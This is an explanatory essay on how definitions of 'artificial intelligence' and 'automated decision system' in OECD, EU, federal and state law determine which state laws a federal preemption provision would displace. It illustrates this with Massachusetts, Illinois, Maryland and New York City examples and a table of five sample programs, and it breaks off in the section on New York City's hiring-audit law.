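# How statutory definitions of artificial intelligence decide which state laws a federal preemption provision reaches

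## How a preemption provision selects the state laws it reaches

Under federal preemption, federal law displaces state law. Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the U.S. Constitution, which puts federal law above state law. Congress and the state legislatures regulate many of the same subjects, including banking, medicines and trucking. When Congress has validly preempted a state rule, courts will not enforce it, even if the state enacted it properly.

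Legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states, according to Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. They favor preemption, arguing that a company that sells across the country might otherwise face fifty sets of AI rules, and that small firms are least able to keep track of them. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, grants that uniform rules would help startups but objects that Congress was proposing to remove state protections without writing federal ones. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, adds that states serve as testing grounds for AI rules, and that a ban on state rules would end the tests.

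Both camps expected the 2025 proposals to stop New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, then still a bill, which would put safety duties on the developers of the most advanced AI. They disagree about laws with less obvious targets, such as those on deceptive selling, job discrimination or government purchasing. Whether a preemption provision reaches those laws depends on how it is drafted.

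Congress can preempt state law without mentioning it. A state rule is preempted if it conflicts with a federal one, or if Congress meant to occupy the whole field, in which case courts must infer from the federal scheme how much room the states keep. Under express preemption, Congress specifies which state laws are barred. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, forbids states to regulate the rates, routes and services of airlines. The AI bills of 2025 and 2026 use express preemption, so their effect depends on how people read a few clauses.

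### Four questions, in order

A preemption provision is the clause of a federal statute or bill that identifies the state laws it would displace. The one that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 was a moratorium that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Deciding whether such a provision reaches a particular state law requires answering four questions.

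1. Does the state law touch the covered technology, meaning the things that the provision names and defines?
2. Does it do to that technology what the operative verb describes, such as "regulating" it or "targeting" it?
3. Does a saving clause, an exception that keeps some state laws in force, return the law to the state?
4. If not, what consequence follows?

A preemption provision's definitions determine which technology it covers. Bills commonly name the AI model, the trained mathematical component, and the AI system, a working product or service that uses AI. Many also name the automated decision system, software whose score, classification or recommendation influences or replaces a human decision. Such a system need not involve machine learning. The House definition covered processes derived from "statistical modeling" and "data analytics", words that could describe a bank's points table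 for loan applicants. Frazier and Thierer call the House definitions broad and think the drafters intended them to be.

A state law can easily affect a covered technology without being aimed at it. A speed limit affects a self-driving car because the software that steers the car has to obey it, although no legislator had software in mind when setting the limit. It is less clear whether a speed limit *regulates* AI, because the House provision left the verb undefined. Black's Law Dictionary, one of several conflicting authorities that Frazier and Thierer cite, defines regulation as "the act or process of controlling by rule or restriction", and a speed limit fits that definition well enough. Frazier and Thierer expect that courts in doubt would confine the word to laws with AI as their direct subject, because of the presumption against preemption. Under this rule of interpretation, Congress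 displaces the traditional powers of the states only if it makes that purpose clear. Frazier and Thierer concede that lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies to express preemption at all.

A hypothetical example shows how the verb and the definition interact. A state's disclosure law requires landlords to tell applicants when software has scored them, its reasons law requires landlords to give every rejected applicant the true reason in writing, and its advertising law bans false claims by any business. A landlord in that state ranks applicants with a small program that adds up points for income and rental history.

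If Congress forbade states to enforce laws "targeting software that scores people", the definition would cover the points program, but the provision would preempt only the disclosure law, because the other two laws do not single out software. If the provision said "regulating" instead of "targeting", there would be an argument against all three. The landlord could argue that the reasons law controls how the program may work, because the program must produce a reason that fits in a letter. The advertising law controls what the program's maker may claim about it.

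If Congress narrows the definition to software trained by machine learning, the points program is no longer covered, and the arguments for preempting the reasons law and the advertising law no longer apply. Had the verb been "targeting" instead of "regulating", those two laws would never have been at risk of preemption, and the narrower definition would have mattered only to the disclosure law. Under "targeting", a wider definition adds the state laws that single out the newly covered software, while under "regulating" it could add every state law that the makers and users of that software have to obey.

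Drafters who choose a broad verb can exempt some laws through a saving clause, sometimes labeled a "rule of construction". The House version exempted a requirement if it applied in the same way to non-AI systems with comparable functions. It also exempted laws whose primary purpose and effect was to ease the adoption of AI and, as Haykel notes, provisions that carry criminal liability. In the invented state, the reasons law and the advertising law would probably be exempt because they apply to landlords whether or not they use software, but the disclosure law would not. There, a provision that preempts laws "regulating" AI but includes a saving clause would reach nearly the same laws as one that preempts laws "targeting" AI without a saving clause.

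The two drafts differ when an AI system has no clear non-AI counterpart. A chatbot that gives medical advice, for example, could be compared to a website, a reference book, or a nurse on a telephone line. Frazier and Thierer rely on the exception to protect generally applicable laws, meaning laws that do not single out AI, but they also list "comparable functions" among the phrases that could lead to litigation. A company that would have no case under "targeting" would have at least some argument under "comparable functions."

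Finally, proposals differ most on what happens to the state laws they reach. The simplest consequence is that the state cannot enforce its law. Preemption then tends to come up as a defense when the state sues a company, and a judge decides whether federal law preempts the claim. The state law stays on the books, and under a moratorium the state may enforce it again when the period ends. Congress can instead withhold federal money from states that enforce the law, in which case the agency that distributes the money interprets the provision first. Or the federal government can sue the state and ask a court to block the law. Haykel expects a ban and a funding condition to have similar practical effects on existing state laws, because both discourage states from regulating.

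### A Massachusetts consumer law that never mentions AI

Three state laws, from Massachusetts, Illinois and Maryland, each raise a different question about the same federal wording. Applying each federal proposal to all three shows how changes in wording affect which laws a proposal reaches.

Massachusetts's Consumer Protection Act, Chapter 93A of the state's General Laws, prohibits unfair and deceptive acts and practices in any trade or commerce, and the state attorney general enforces it. The statute does not mention AI. In April 2024 Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell issued an advisory stating that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they would to anything else. Frazier and Thierer quote the advisory in support of the moratorium, as evidence that general law already covers many of the harms people fear from AI.

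Campbell acted on her advisory fifteen months later, on July 10, 2025, when she announced that the student lender Earnest Operations had agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations and settled instead of litigating, so the case shows what a state will allege under Chapter 93A but not what a court would accept.

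The allegations concern underwriting, the decision whether to lend and at what price. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement document itself, describes a process that ran partly on software and partly on human discretion:

- Until 2018, underwriters could in practice override the software's recommendations, with no written policy for exceptions, and some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different outcomes.
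- The software for refinancing student loans began as a "scorecard model", for which people chose the variables and the weights. Until September 2017 one variable was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate of loan defaults associated with a given college. The office alleged that this variable was more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones.
- Until June 2023 a "knockout rule" automatically turned away anyone without at least a green card, before any assessment of ability to repay.
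- Letters to rejected applicants gave inaccurate or vague reasons. Employees picked the reasons from a drop-down menu, and the menu lacked some of the real ones.

The office also alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group than for another. All of these claims rest on the same sentence about unfair and deceptive practices, but only some involve anything a federal bill might define as AI. An underwriter's hunch involves no software, the knockout rule is a fixed if-then test, and the scorecard is arithmetic with weights that people guessed at. The settlement defines "Artificial Intelligence Model" broadly enough to cover any algorithmic tool Earnest uses for automated lending decisions, with or without machine learning. A federal definition built around trained models could exclude the scorecard, while one that includes automated decision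 systems would very likely cover it.

The verb "regulating" is harder to apply. Chapter 93A applies equally to a loan officer and an algorithm, but the settlement requires Earnest to test its underwriting models every year for compliance with fair lending law, keep an inventory of their training data and parameters, and set up an algorithmic oversight team. Whether a state that enforces a general statute on such terms is enforcing a law "regulating" AI depends on what one looks at. The answer is no based on the statute but may well be yes based on what the company now has to do, and a preemption provision that refers only to "any law" does little to settle which is right. Several of the claims also take their standard from the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which would help Massachusetts under any saving clause that spares requirements federal law already imposes.

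### An Illinois civil rights law with an AI subsection

The Illinois Human Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate in hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge and other terms of work. In 2024 the state amended it through HB 3773 (*Public Act 103-0804*), which took effect on January 1, 2026. The Human Rights Act covers anyone who employs at least one person in Illinois for 20 or more weeks of the year, as well as state and local government and every party to a public contract. It makes an exception for religious organizations that hire people of a particular religion for their own activities.

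The amendment adds a subsection titled "Use of artificial intelligence". An employer now commits a civil rights violation if its use of AI results in discrimination against members of protected classes, which are groups defined by traits such as race, sex or age. It also commits one if it uses zip codes as a proxy for those classes or fails to notify employees that it uses AI for employment decisions. The state's human rights department must write rules on the timing and form of the notice.

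A preemption provision aimed at laws "regulating" AI fits the notice duty almost perfectly, since the subsection puts no matching duty on an employer who sorts résumés by hand. The ban on discriminatory effects is more open to argument. Illinois could defend it as the old prohibition applied to a new tool. An employer could answer that it names AI and prohibits discriminatory effects, whereas the general ban covers acting "on the basis of unlawful discrimination". The zip code clause may not be an AI rule at all if an employer could violate it without using AI, and despite the subsection's title, the clause's grammar does not clearly require that AI do the sorting.

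The four questions can give different answers for neighboring lines of one statute, so a federal provision's effect depends heavily on whether it removes whole laws or parts of them. Frazier and Thierer assume it removes parts. They give the example of a state privacy law to which legislators add a duty for companies that use AI models, and write that the added duty may be preempted while the general law remains in force. On that reasoning, an Illinois applicant rejected by biased software would lose any claim under the AI subsection but could still sue under the general ban, though the applicant might never learn that software had made the choice.

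### A Maryland law that binds the state's own agencies

The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024* governs the AI that state agencies buy and use. It applies to executive branch units and, in modified form, to public universities, though it leaves their purely academic and research uses of AI largely unregulated. The act does not cover the attorney general, the comptroller or the treasurer, but they must adopt compatible policies for high-risk AI. "High-risk" includes AI that is significantly likely to affect civil rights, equal opportunities, privacy or access to critical resources, and AI that could significantly affect human life, well-being or critical infrastructure.

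The main prohibition, in FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-805* (2025), has barred agencies since July 1, 2025, from procuring or deploying a new system that employs AI unless the system complies with the state's policies. FindLaw's *Maryland Code, State Finance and Procurement § 3.5-803* (2025) also required agencies to inventory their high-risk systems by December 1, 2025, listing each system's vendor, purpose and latest impact assessment result. The first impact assessments are due by December 31, 2026, for high-risk systems bought on or after February 1, 2026, and by July 1, 2027, for older ones.

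On its face the Act regulates only government, and a state deciding what to buy looks more like a customer, free to choose, than a regulator. But the conditions a state sets for its purchases also affect its suppliers. The Maryland Department of Information Technology's *The State of Maryland's Responsible AI Policy* (2025) directs agencies to make their contractors comply with the policy and to obtain technical documentation, including which model a system uses. It also bans some uses, such as covert real-time biometric identification and software that classifies people's emotions. A vendor that wants Maryland's business therefore faces documentation and design conditions much like those a regulator would set, though it can decline them by not bidding.

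The Maryland Act clearly concerns covered technology because it names AI throughout. Whether a federal provision would preempt it depends on whether "regulating" includes a government's instructions to itself, and on whether the provision contains a saving clause for procurement.

### Five federal proposals and actions

- **May 2025:** The House passes H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws.
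- **June 2025:** The Senate Commerce Committee ties federal broadband money to a pause in state AI regulation; on July 1, as Hung records, the Senate strikes the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.
- **December 2025:** President Trump signs an executive order that relies on lawsuits and funding conditions to discourage state AI laws.
- **2026:** Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, puts forward an AI bill with its own preemption provision.
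- **June 2026:** A draft of the Great American AI Act offers another.

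## What counts as an AI system in OECD, EU, federal and state law

Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026), a handbook of legal definitions, traces nearly all definitions of AI in existing and proposed law to four families. One began with a 2018 U.S. defense statute, and another with a 2019 recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The European Union, Congress, California, Colorado and Texas have all borrowed the OECD's definition with small changes in wording, some of which determine whether a given program counts as AI.

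Five programs make the differences easier to see:

- **Bid spreadsheet.** City staff mark each bidder on price, quality and delivery time. The sheet multiplies each mark by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
- **Benefits rules engine.** Programmers turned the eligibility rules for a public benefit into if-then statements, and the program decides each claim.
- **Credit scorecard.** A lender fitted it by logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates from past loans how much each fact about a borrower raises or lowers the odds of default.
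- **Résumé ranker.** A company trained it on the records of earlier applicants and hires.
- **Chatbot.** It runs on a large language model, which learned to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing.

In daily use the spreadsheet and the scorecard do the same kind of arithmetic. The spreadsheet computes

total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

where each x is a bidder's mark and each w is a weight. The scorecard computes

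ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

where p is the estimated probability that the borrower will default. What separates them is the origin of the weights. A procurement officer picked each w. A fitting procedure found the b values that best match how the lender's past loans turned out.

### The OECD wording, element by element

The OECD adopted its first definition in May 2019. According to Custis, Walker and colleagues, writing for the Aspen handbook, it defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works toward "human-defined objectives" and can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. It adds that such systems vary in their autonomy.

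The OECD revised this wording in November 2023. An AI system now has "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The revised text gives four examples of outputs: decisions, recommendations, predictions and content. Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act follows the revision closely. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the article by dividing its definition into seven elements, six of which exclude hardly any software.

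The "machine-based" requirement excludes a loan officer's unaided judgment, but every computer program meets it. The European Commission interprets the term to include quantum computers and even biological systems that can compute.

The 2019 wording required people to set the objectives. Christine Custis points out that this fits badly with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks and may choose some of their own goals. The 2023 wording allows implicit objectives. The Commission explains that a developer encodes an explicit objective directly, for instance as a cost function to minimize, while an implicit one emerges from the training data or the system's behavior. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, finds the distinction obscure. If someone asks a system for a sandwich and it sets out to fetch bread, fetching bread may be an implicit objective, but a person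 still set the goal. She also objects that the revision removed people from the definition altogether. All five programs have an objective under either wording, so the dispute does not help classify them.

The EU text requires autonomy, but the requirement is easy to meet. The Commission considers a system autonomous enough if it produces an output that no person controlled or exactly specified, even if someone typed in the inputs. A spreadsheet formula may well pass that test. The text does not require adaptiveness, the capacity to keep learning in use, because Article 3(1) provides only that a system "may" have it.

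The OECD's 2019 list of outputs had three items, none of which obviously described an essay or a picture. The 2023 revision added "content" a year after the launch of ChatGPT. The European Commission concedes that one can describe generated text as a series of predictions, so the older list arguably covered chatbots, but the revision makes this explicit.

The remaining element, influence on a physical or virtual environment, is easy to satisfy because a program that influenced nothing would be of little use. Mitchell gives the example of a weather forecast, which influences the physical world when people put on coats or farmers delay planting.

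### What the verb "infers" changed

The inference requirement mostly determines which of these programs count as AI. Under the 2019 wording, a program had to *make* a prediction, recommendation or decision. The benefits engine plainly decides claims, and the bid spreadsheet arguably recommends a winner. Under the 2023 wording, a program has to infer *how to generate* its outputs, so it must work out the method as well as the answer. The spreadsheet does not do this, because an officer specified how to total the bids, but the scorecard's weights did come from the data.

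This reading depends on how the scorecard was built, because once installed it learns nothing further and adds up points much as the spreadsheet does. The European Commission reads "infers how to generate" as referring mainly to the building phase, when developers use techniques such as machine learning to derive the system's method. It adds that a system need not show all seven elements throughout its life. A scorecard fitted to data in 2015 and unchanged since could still qualify.

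Mitchell thinks "infers" was a poor choice. In ordinary English, inferring is done by minds, so the word suggests that AI systems think. ELIZA, an early chatbot, and SYSTRAN, a translation program, are well-known examples of AI, but they followed rules that people had written, and she doubts that such programs infer anything in either the everyday or the technical sense. She thinks the definition does cover conventional weather forecasting, which uses equations from physics and which few people call AI.

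Her two complaints conflict. If "infers how to generate" requires a system to derive its own method, it excludes ELIZA, but it should also exclude a forecast whose equations physicists wrote. If it requires only that outputs follow from inputs, it includes both, along with most other software. The Commission leans toward the stricter reading and goes further on weather by excluding physics simulations even when machine learning speeds them up. The revision therefore narrowed the definition for hand-written programs and widened it for chatbots and agents.

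### The simple systems that the European Commission leaves out

The European Commission approved draft guidelines on the AI Act's definition of an AI system on February 6, 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and issued the final text on July 29. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has said it will update the guidelines as practical questions come up.

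The guidelines start from recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. It distinguishes AI from simpler traditional software and from systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The Commission then describes four groups of systems that it regards as outside the definition:

- **Mathematical optimization.** Systems that improve, speed up or approximate established methods, such as software that predicts network traffic to allocate a satellite's bandwidth.
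- **Basic data processing.** Database searches, ordinary spreadsheets without AI features, and dashboards that chart sales without recommending anything.
- **Classical heuristics.** Rule-of-thumb programs, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions with a fixed formula.
- **Simple prediction.** Programs that a basic statistical rule could match, such as one that uses last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast.

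The bid spreadsheet is clearly basic data processing. The rules engine is harder to classify, because recital 12 also counts "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as AI techniques. The Commission's example is the early medical expert system, in which programmers encoded doctors' knowledge as rules and the program reasoned from a patient's symptoms to a diagnosis. A benefits engine works in much the same way. One rule establishes who belongs to the household, another uses that result to calculate household income, and a third compares the income with a limit. A lawyer could use the guidelines to describe this either as a set of fixed instructions or as a knowledge base with a deductive engine.

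The European Commission's guidelines classify some examples as AI and closely similar ones as non-AI. They list search methods among AI techniques but exclude a chess program that works by search. They include expert systems for diagnosis, but later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds no obvious logic in the examples and says the guidelines magnify a contradiction in recital 12. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from the civil liberties group ICCL, reaches a similar conclusion.

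Whether a credit scorecard counts as an AI system under EU law depends on one ambiguous sentence in the Commission's guidelines. The Commission excludes systems "used to improve mathematical optimisation", or to accelerate and approximate traditional methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The journalist Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression. *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, from the law firm CMS, presents regression as an example of systems for improving mathematical optimization, a narrower category. Data Protection Report wrote only that regression methods "could" fall out of scope.

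On the narrow reading, the exclusion covers a tool that helps engineers run a regression faster, but not a scorecard that a bank uses to judge people. Other parts of the guidelines favor this reading. The Commission gives fraud detection trained on labeled transactions as a clear case of supervised learning, or learning from examples marked with the right answer. A scorecard fitted to loans labeled "repaid" or "defaulted" learns in the same way. But the Commission also treats long and settled use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, and lenders have long used scorecards. The exclusion for programs that a basic statistical rule could match in performance might also apply, though the Commission's examples of such programs are mostly plain averages, which are much cruder than a fitted scorecard.

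### Two federal definitions

Congress defined AI twice in under three years, for different purposes. It wrote the earlier definition into section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, the annual statute that sets U.S. defense policy. As Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, explains, Congress wanted a common vocabulary for a very large department, a senior official to oversee its AI work, and a basis for spending billions of dollars. The section provides that AI "includes" five things:

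1. systems that perform tasks in unpredictable conditions without significant human oversight, or that learn from data;
2. systems that solve tasks calling for human-like perception, planning, communication or similar abilities;
3. systems designed to think or act like a human;
4. techniques, including machine learning, "designed to approximate a cognitive task";
5. systems designed to act rationally, including software agents and robots.

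A program needs to match only one item, and the word "includes" leaves room for others. Dalton, who directs technology policy at the R Street Institute, finds the fourth item particularly vague and thinks it could arguably cover recommendation algorithms, basic statistical models or rule-based systems. Even adding up weighted marks is a mental task.

*Memo 25-21* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), governs federal agencies' own civilian use of AI. It adopts the section 238(g) definition but excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". It also provides that no system is too simple to qualify, whatever the type of model and however little training data it used. OMB and the European Commission therefore agree about the bid spreadsheet but disagree about the scorecard, because a trained model can be too simple for the EU definition,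 at least on the broad reading of the guidelines, but not for OMB's.

Congress wrote the other definition for the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research. It is codified at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) (U.S. Code, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, 2024). The first sentence repeats the OECD's 2019 text almost exactly. Another describes AI systems as using machine and human inputs to perceive environments, abstract those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to work out options.

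That further sentence may either describe how AI usually works or set conditions. If it only describes, the federal definition is as wide as the OECD's 2019 wording, so the rules engine is AI and the spreadsheet may be too. If it sets conditions, a program qualifies only when automated analysis produced its model. The condition about abstraction then has much the same effect as "infers" in the 2023 wording and excludes programs with human-written rules. The grammar slightly favors a condition, since a program that does none of the three things hardly matches a sentence about what "artificial intelligence systems" do. However, the opening sentence uses the word "means" and is complete without the further sentence, which supports the descriptive reading.

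Nathan Walker, who teaches AI law at Rutgers University, notes in the commentaries by Custis and colleagues that the 2020 definition lacks the word "generate". He thinks it covers generative AI anyway, since prediction underlies generation, but warns that people could misread the omission. He wants Congress to adopt a definition closer to the current OECD wording. He also criticizes OMB for relying on section 238(g), which he considers outdated.

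Presidents Biden and Trump have used the 2020 definition in six executive orders, by Walker's count. One of them, Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, kept the statutory meaning of "artificial intelligence" but widened its reach by defining an "AI system" as any software, hardware, tool or utility that works "in whole or in part using AI". Under that wording, a payroll program with one AI feature is an AI system. OMB's memo instead uses a 2022 statute's definition of "AI system", which exempts common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors.

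### California, Colorado and Texas

*U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont 2024), a report for the Future of Privacy Forum, found a consensus among state lawmakers on the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system. Some state definitions depart slightly from the OECD's wording, and those differences still matter.

In September 2024, California adopted a single definition of AI for several existing laws. *California Assembly Bill 2885* (2024) defines AI as "an engineered or machine-based system" that varies in autonomy and can infer from its input how to generate outputs that can influence an environment. The bill does not list types of output, so any kind can qualify. A California Assembly committee said the bill was meant to align state law with other major definitions.

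At first the definition had little effect. According to the legislative tracker MultiState, it applied to provisions on AI studies and inventories of the state's own systems. Legislators then reused the same words in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.1*, part of a transparency law for generative AI services with more than a million monthly users. They also used them in California's *AB 316*, which stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, so the definition now affects which defenses a company may raise in court.

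The Colorado AI Act of 2024 (Senate Bill 24-205) omitted autonomy from its definition and covered "any" machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs for "any" explicit or implicit objective. In her commentary for Custis and colleagues, the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury reads it as covering any technique with inferential capabilities, "whether rule-based, statistical, or driven by machine learning". Legislators could define AI this broadly because the main duties applied only to "high-risk" systems used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. The act also exempted calculators, spell-checkers and other everyday tools unless they made such decisions.

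Colorado's definition never took effect, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, weeks before the original law was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not define an AI system. It regulates "automated decision-making technology", a term that depends on what software does to people, not on how developers built it.

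Texas moved the other way, replacing a definition that named a technique with one based on inference. As first introduced, the bill that became the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA) tied "artificial intelligence system" to machine learning and to technologies that use data "to train statistical models". That definition would have settled two of the hardest cases by covering a logistic scorecard, which is a statistical model trained on data, and excluding a hand-written rules engine, which is not. The enacted version, in force since January 1, 2026, uses the inference formula in words that nearly match Colorado's 2024 text. This formula is harder to apply to borderline systems, but more jurisdictions use it.

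A state can also regulate AI without defining it. MultiState's *What Is AI?* describes how New York outlawed intimate deepfakes by adding images "created or altered by digitization" to an existing statute on intimate images. Whether a preemption provision reaches such a law depends on the federal definition and the provision's operative verb, because the state law has no definition to compare. Where a state does define AI, its definition may cover different programs than the federal one. If the state definition is broader, a court could bar enforcement against a trained model but still allow it against a rules engine.

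### Five programs under seven definitions

In the table, "disputed" means that lawyers, officials or specialists have given conflicting interpretations of how the definition, or nearly identical wording elsewhere, applies to that kind of program. "Unclear" means that the doubt comes only from the wording. The other entries apply the text as written.

| Definition | Bid spreadsheet | Benefits rules engine | Credit scorecard (logistic regression) | Trained résumé ranker | Chatbot on a large language model |
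|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Arguably yes: the totals recommend a winner | Yes: it makes decisions toward a goal that people set | Yes: it predicts default | Yes: it recommends candidates | Probably yes: "content" is missing, but the model works by prediction |
| OECD, 2023 | No: staff supplied the method | Disputed: the OECD counts knowledge-based approaches, while Mitchell doubts that rule-based programs infer | Yes: the weights came from loan data | Yes: it learned to rank from data | Yes: it generates content |
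| EU AI Act, Article 3(1), with the guidelines | No: basic data processing | Disputed: human-written rules are out, encoded expert knowledge is in | Disputed: Bertuzzi reports a general exclusion of regression, CMS a narrower one | Yes: supervised learning | Yes: it generates content |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Unclear: no, if the sentence on models sets conditions | Unclear, for the same reason | Probably yes: automated analysis produced the model | Yes: it has a trained model and recommends | Probably yes: Walker's argument from prediction |
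| Section 238(g) | Disputed: Dalton finds the fourth item vague enough for rule-based systems, OMB excludes them | Disputed, for the same reason | Yes: it learns from data, and OMB sets no minimum complexity | Yes: it learns from data | Yes: OMB lists generative AI |
| California AB 2885 | No: it does not infer its method | Disputed: same verb as in the OECD's 2023 text | Yes: the weights came from loan data | Yes: it learned to rank from data | Yes: any kind of output counts |
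| Colorado SB 24-205 (repealed) and Texas TRAIGA | Probably no: it does not infer its method | Disputed: Chowdhury counts rule-based systems under Colorado's text, Mitchell's doubt about "infers" applies to both | Yes: Chowdhury counts statistical systems | Yes: it learned to rank from data | Yes: it generates content |

All seven definitions cover the résumé ranker, and the chatbot is fairly easy to classify. The definitions disagree about older kinds of software, which banks and benefits offices used long before the current wave of AI and to which ordinary consumer protection and civil rights laws already apply. Earnest's early scorecard in the Massachusetts case had hand-picked weights, so it is closer to the spreadsheet than to the fitted scorecard. The OECD's 2019 wording would very likely cover it, but the 2023 wording probably would not.

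### Why breadth costs more in a preemption provision

The harm from an overbroad definition depends on what the law attaches to it. When federal agencies list their uses of AI each year, a mistaken entry creates some extra paperwork, so OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) instructs agencies in doubt to "err on the side of inclusion". An overbroad definition does more harm in a defense budget, but the harm is still limited. Dalton warns of "AI washing", in which people label conventional software as AI to win money or prestige. This can waste public funds, but it doesn't take away anyone's legal protections.

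Laws that impose heavier duties usually define AI broadly, then apply those duties to a narrower set of systems. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the AI Act, because its duties attach mainly to prohibited and high-risk uses and to a few kinds of system that must be transparent. Colorado's 2024 act similarly used a high-risk category. Rice and colleagues describe the definition of AI as the first of five steps by which state bills set their scope, followed by the type of decision, the software's role in it, the people regulated and the exceptions. They found that lawmakers struggled most with the software's role. Industry representatives feared that a low threshold for that role would cover calculators and Excel, which shows how much the scope of these bills depends on the later steps.

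A preemption provision may have no such later steps. If it bars states from enforcing laws "regulating" AI, the definition sets the outer limit of what states lose. Suppose a state requires a human official to review every computer-made denial of benefits. Under a federal definition that copies the OECD's 2019 wording, the rules engine is AI even though it contains no machine learning, and a contractor that runs it could argue that the state may not enforce the review requirement. Under the stricter reading of "infers", the contractor's argument fails at the first of the four questions.

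A wide definition of AI in a regulatory law extends duties that one legislature wrote and can trim if they prove excessive, whereas in a preemption provision it removes duties that many legislatures wrote over decades, often without AI in mind. The federal drafters are unlikely to have reviewed all of those duties. Dalton observes that section 238(g) has caused problems as a template for regulation, which needs more precision than budgeting does. He is discussing rules that regulate AI directly, but his reasoning applies at least as well to a provision that cancels rules.

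Doubt about whether a system counts as AI is also harder to resolve in preemption cases. OMB could settle for federal agencies, in one sentence of a memo, that systems with only human-defined rules do not count. When a company raises preemption as a defense, the same question goes to a judge, and courts may disagree for years. Meanwhile, a state attorney general with a limited budget may prefer cases where the defendant cannot make that argument.

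The case for broad and stable definitions is nonetheless serious. Companies that sell in many places benefit from checking their product against one definition instead of several, and Walker reports that the Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, has recommended the OECD wording. If each preemption bill had its own definition, a product might count as AI under a state law but not under the federal provision that would otherwise preempt that law. Shared wording also lets courts and regulators learn from one another's decisions.

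Narrow definitions also become outdated. The 2020 statute listed the outputs that mattered at the time, but within two years ChatGPT had made its omission of "content" conspicuous. A definition tied to machine learning might likewise miss a future technique. Dalton, despite his criticism, credits the breadth of section 238(g) with covering methods not yet invented in 2018, which matters to a department that plans over decades. Fairness is another argument for a broad definition, since a simple model can be used to deny someone a loan as effectively as a complicated one. Exempting simple models also gives vendors a reason to describe their products as simple.

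Supporters of preemption have another reason to want a broad definition. If a federal provision covered only systems that infer, a state could rewrite its AI rules to cover all scoring software. A court might still bar enforcement against trained models, but the rules would remain in force for other software, and companies would have to argue about whether each product infers. In 2026, Colorado moved from "artificial intelligence" to "automated decision-making technology", a term that can include programs with hand-written rules.

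These are good reasons for stable wording, but most of them concern laws that regulate or fund AI. Uniform wording helps a company little if it also puts state laws about ordinary software in doubt. A drafter can keep the shared definition and limit the damage with a narrow verb or a saving clause, as in the landlord example. A drafter worried about relabeling also doesn't have to stretch the definition of AI to cover a rules engine. The House listed automated decision systems separately in its 2025 moratorium, which at least made the choice to cover such software explicit.

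## What counts as an automated decision tool in state law

Some state and local laws define the software they regulate by its role in deciding who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, rather than by whether it is AI. New York City's term is "automated employment decision tool", California and Colorado regulate automated decision-making technology, and many general privacy laws refer to "profiling". Applying these laws doesn't require deciding whether a credit scorecard infers anything.

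Drafters of these laws must decide how much the software's output has to influence a decision for the law to apply. A law can cover software that *assists* a human decision, software that is a *substantial factor* in it, or only software that *replaces* it. A law that covers assistance is very broad, because almost any office program assists some decision. A law that requires replacement may cover very little, since a company can usually have a person sign off at the end of the process.

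Drafters also have to decide how to treat calculators, spreadsheets, databases and spam filters. These tools process information about people and usually make no decisions, but a spreadsheet can rank employees for dismissal, and a spam filter can discard a job application. If a statute exempts these tools outright, a company can avoid the law by moving its scoring formula into a spreadsheet. Exempting them only while they play no part in decisions adds little, because the definition already excludes such tools.

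### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use an automated employment decision tool to screen job candidates, or employees up for promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The law does not cover dismissals or pay.

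The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different sex and racial groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

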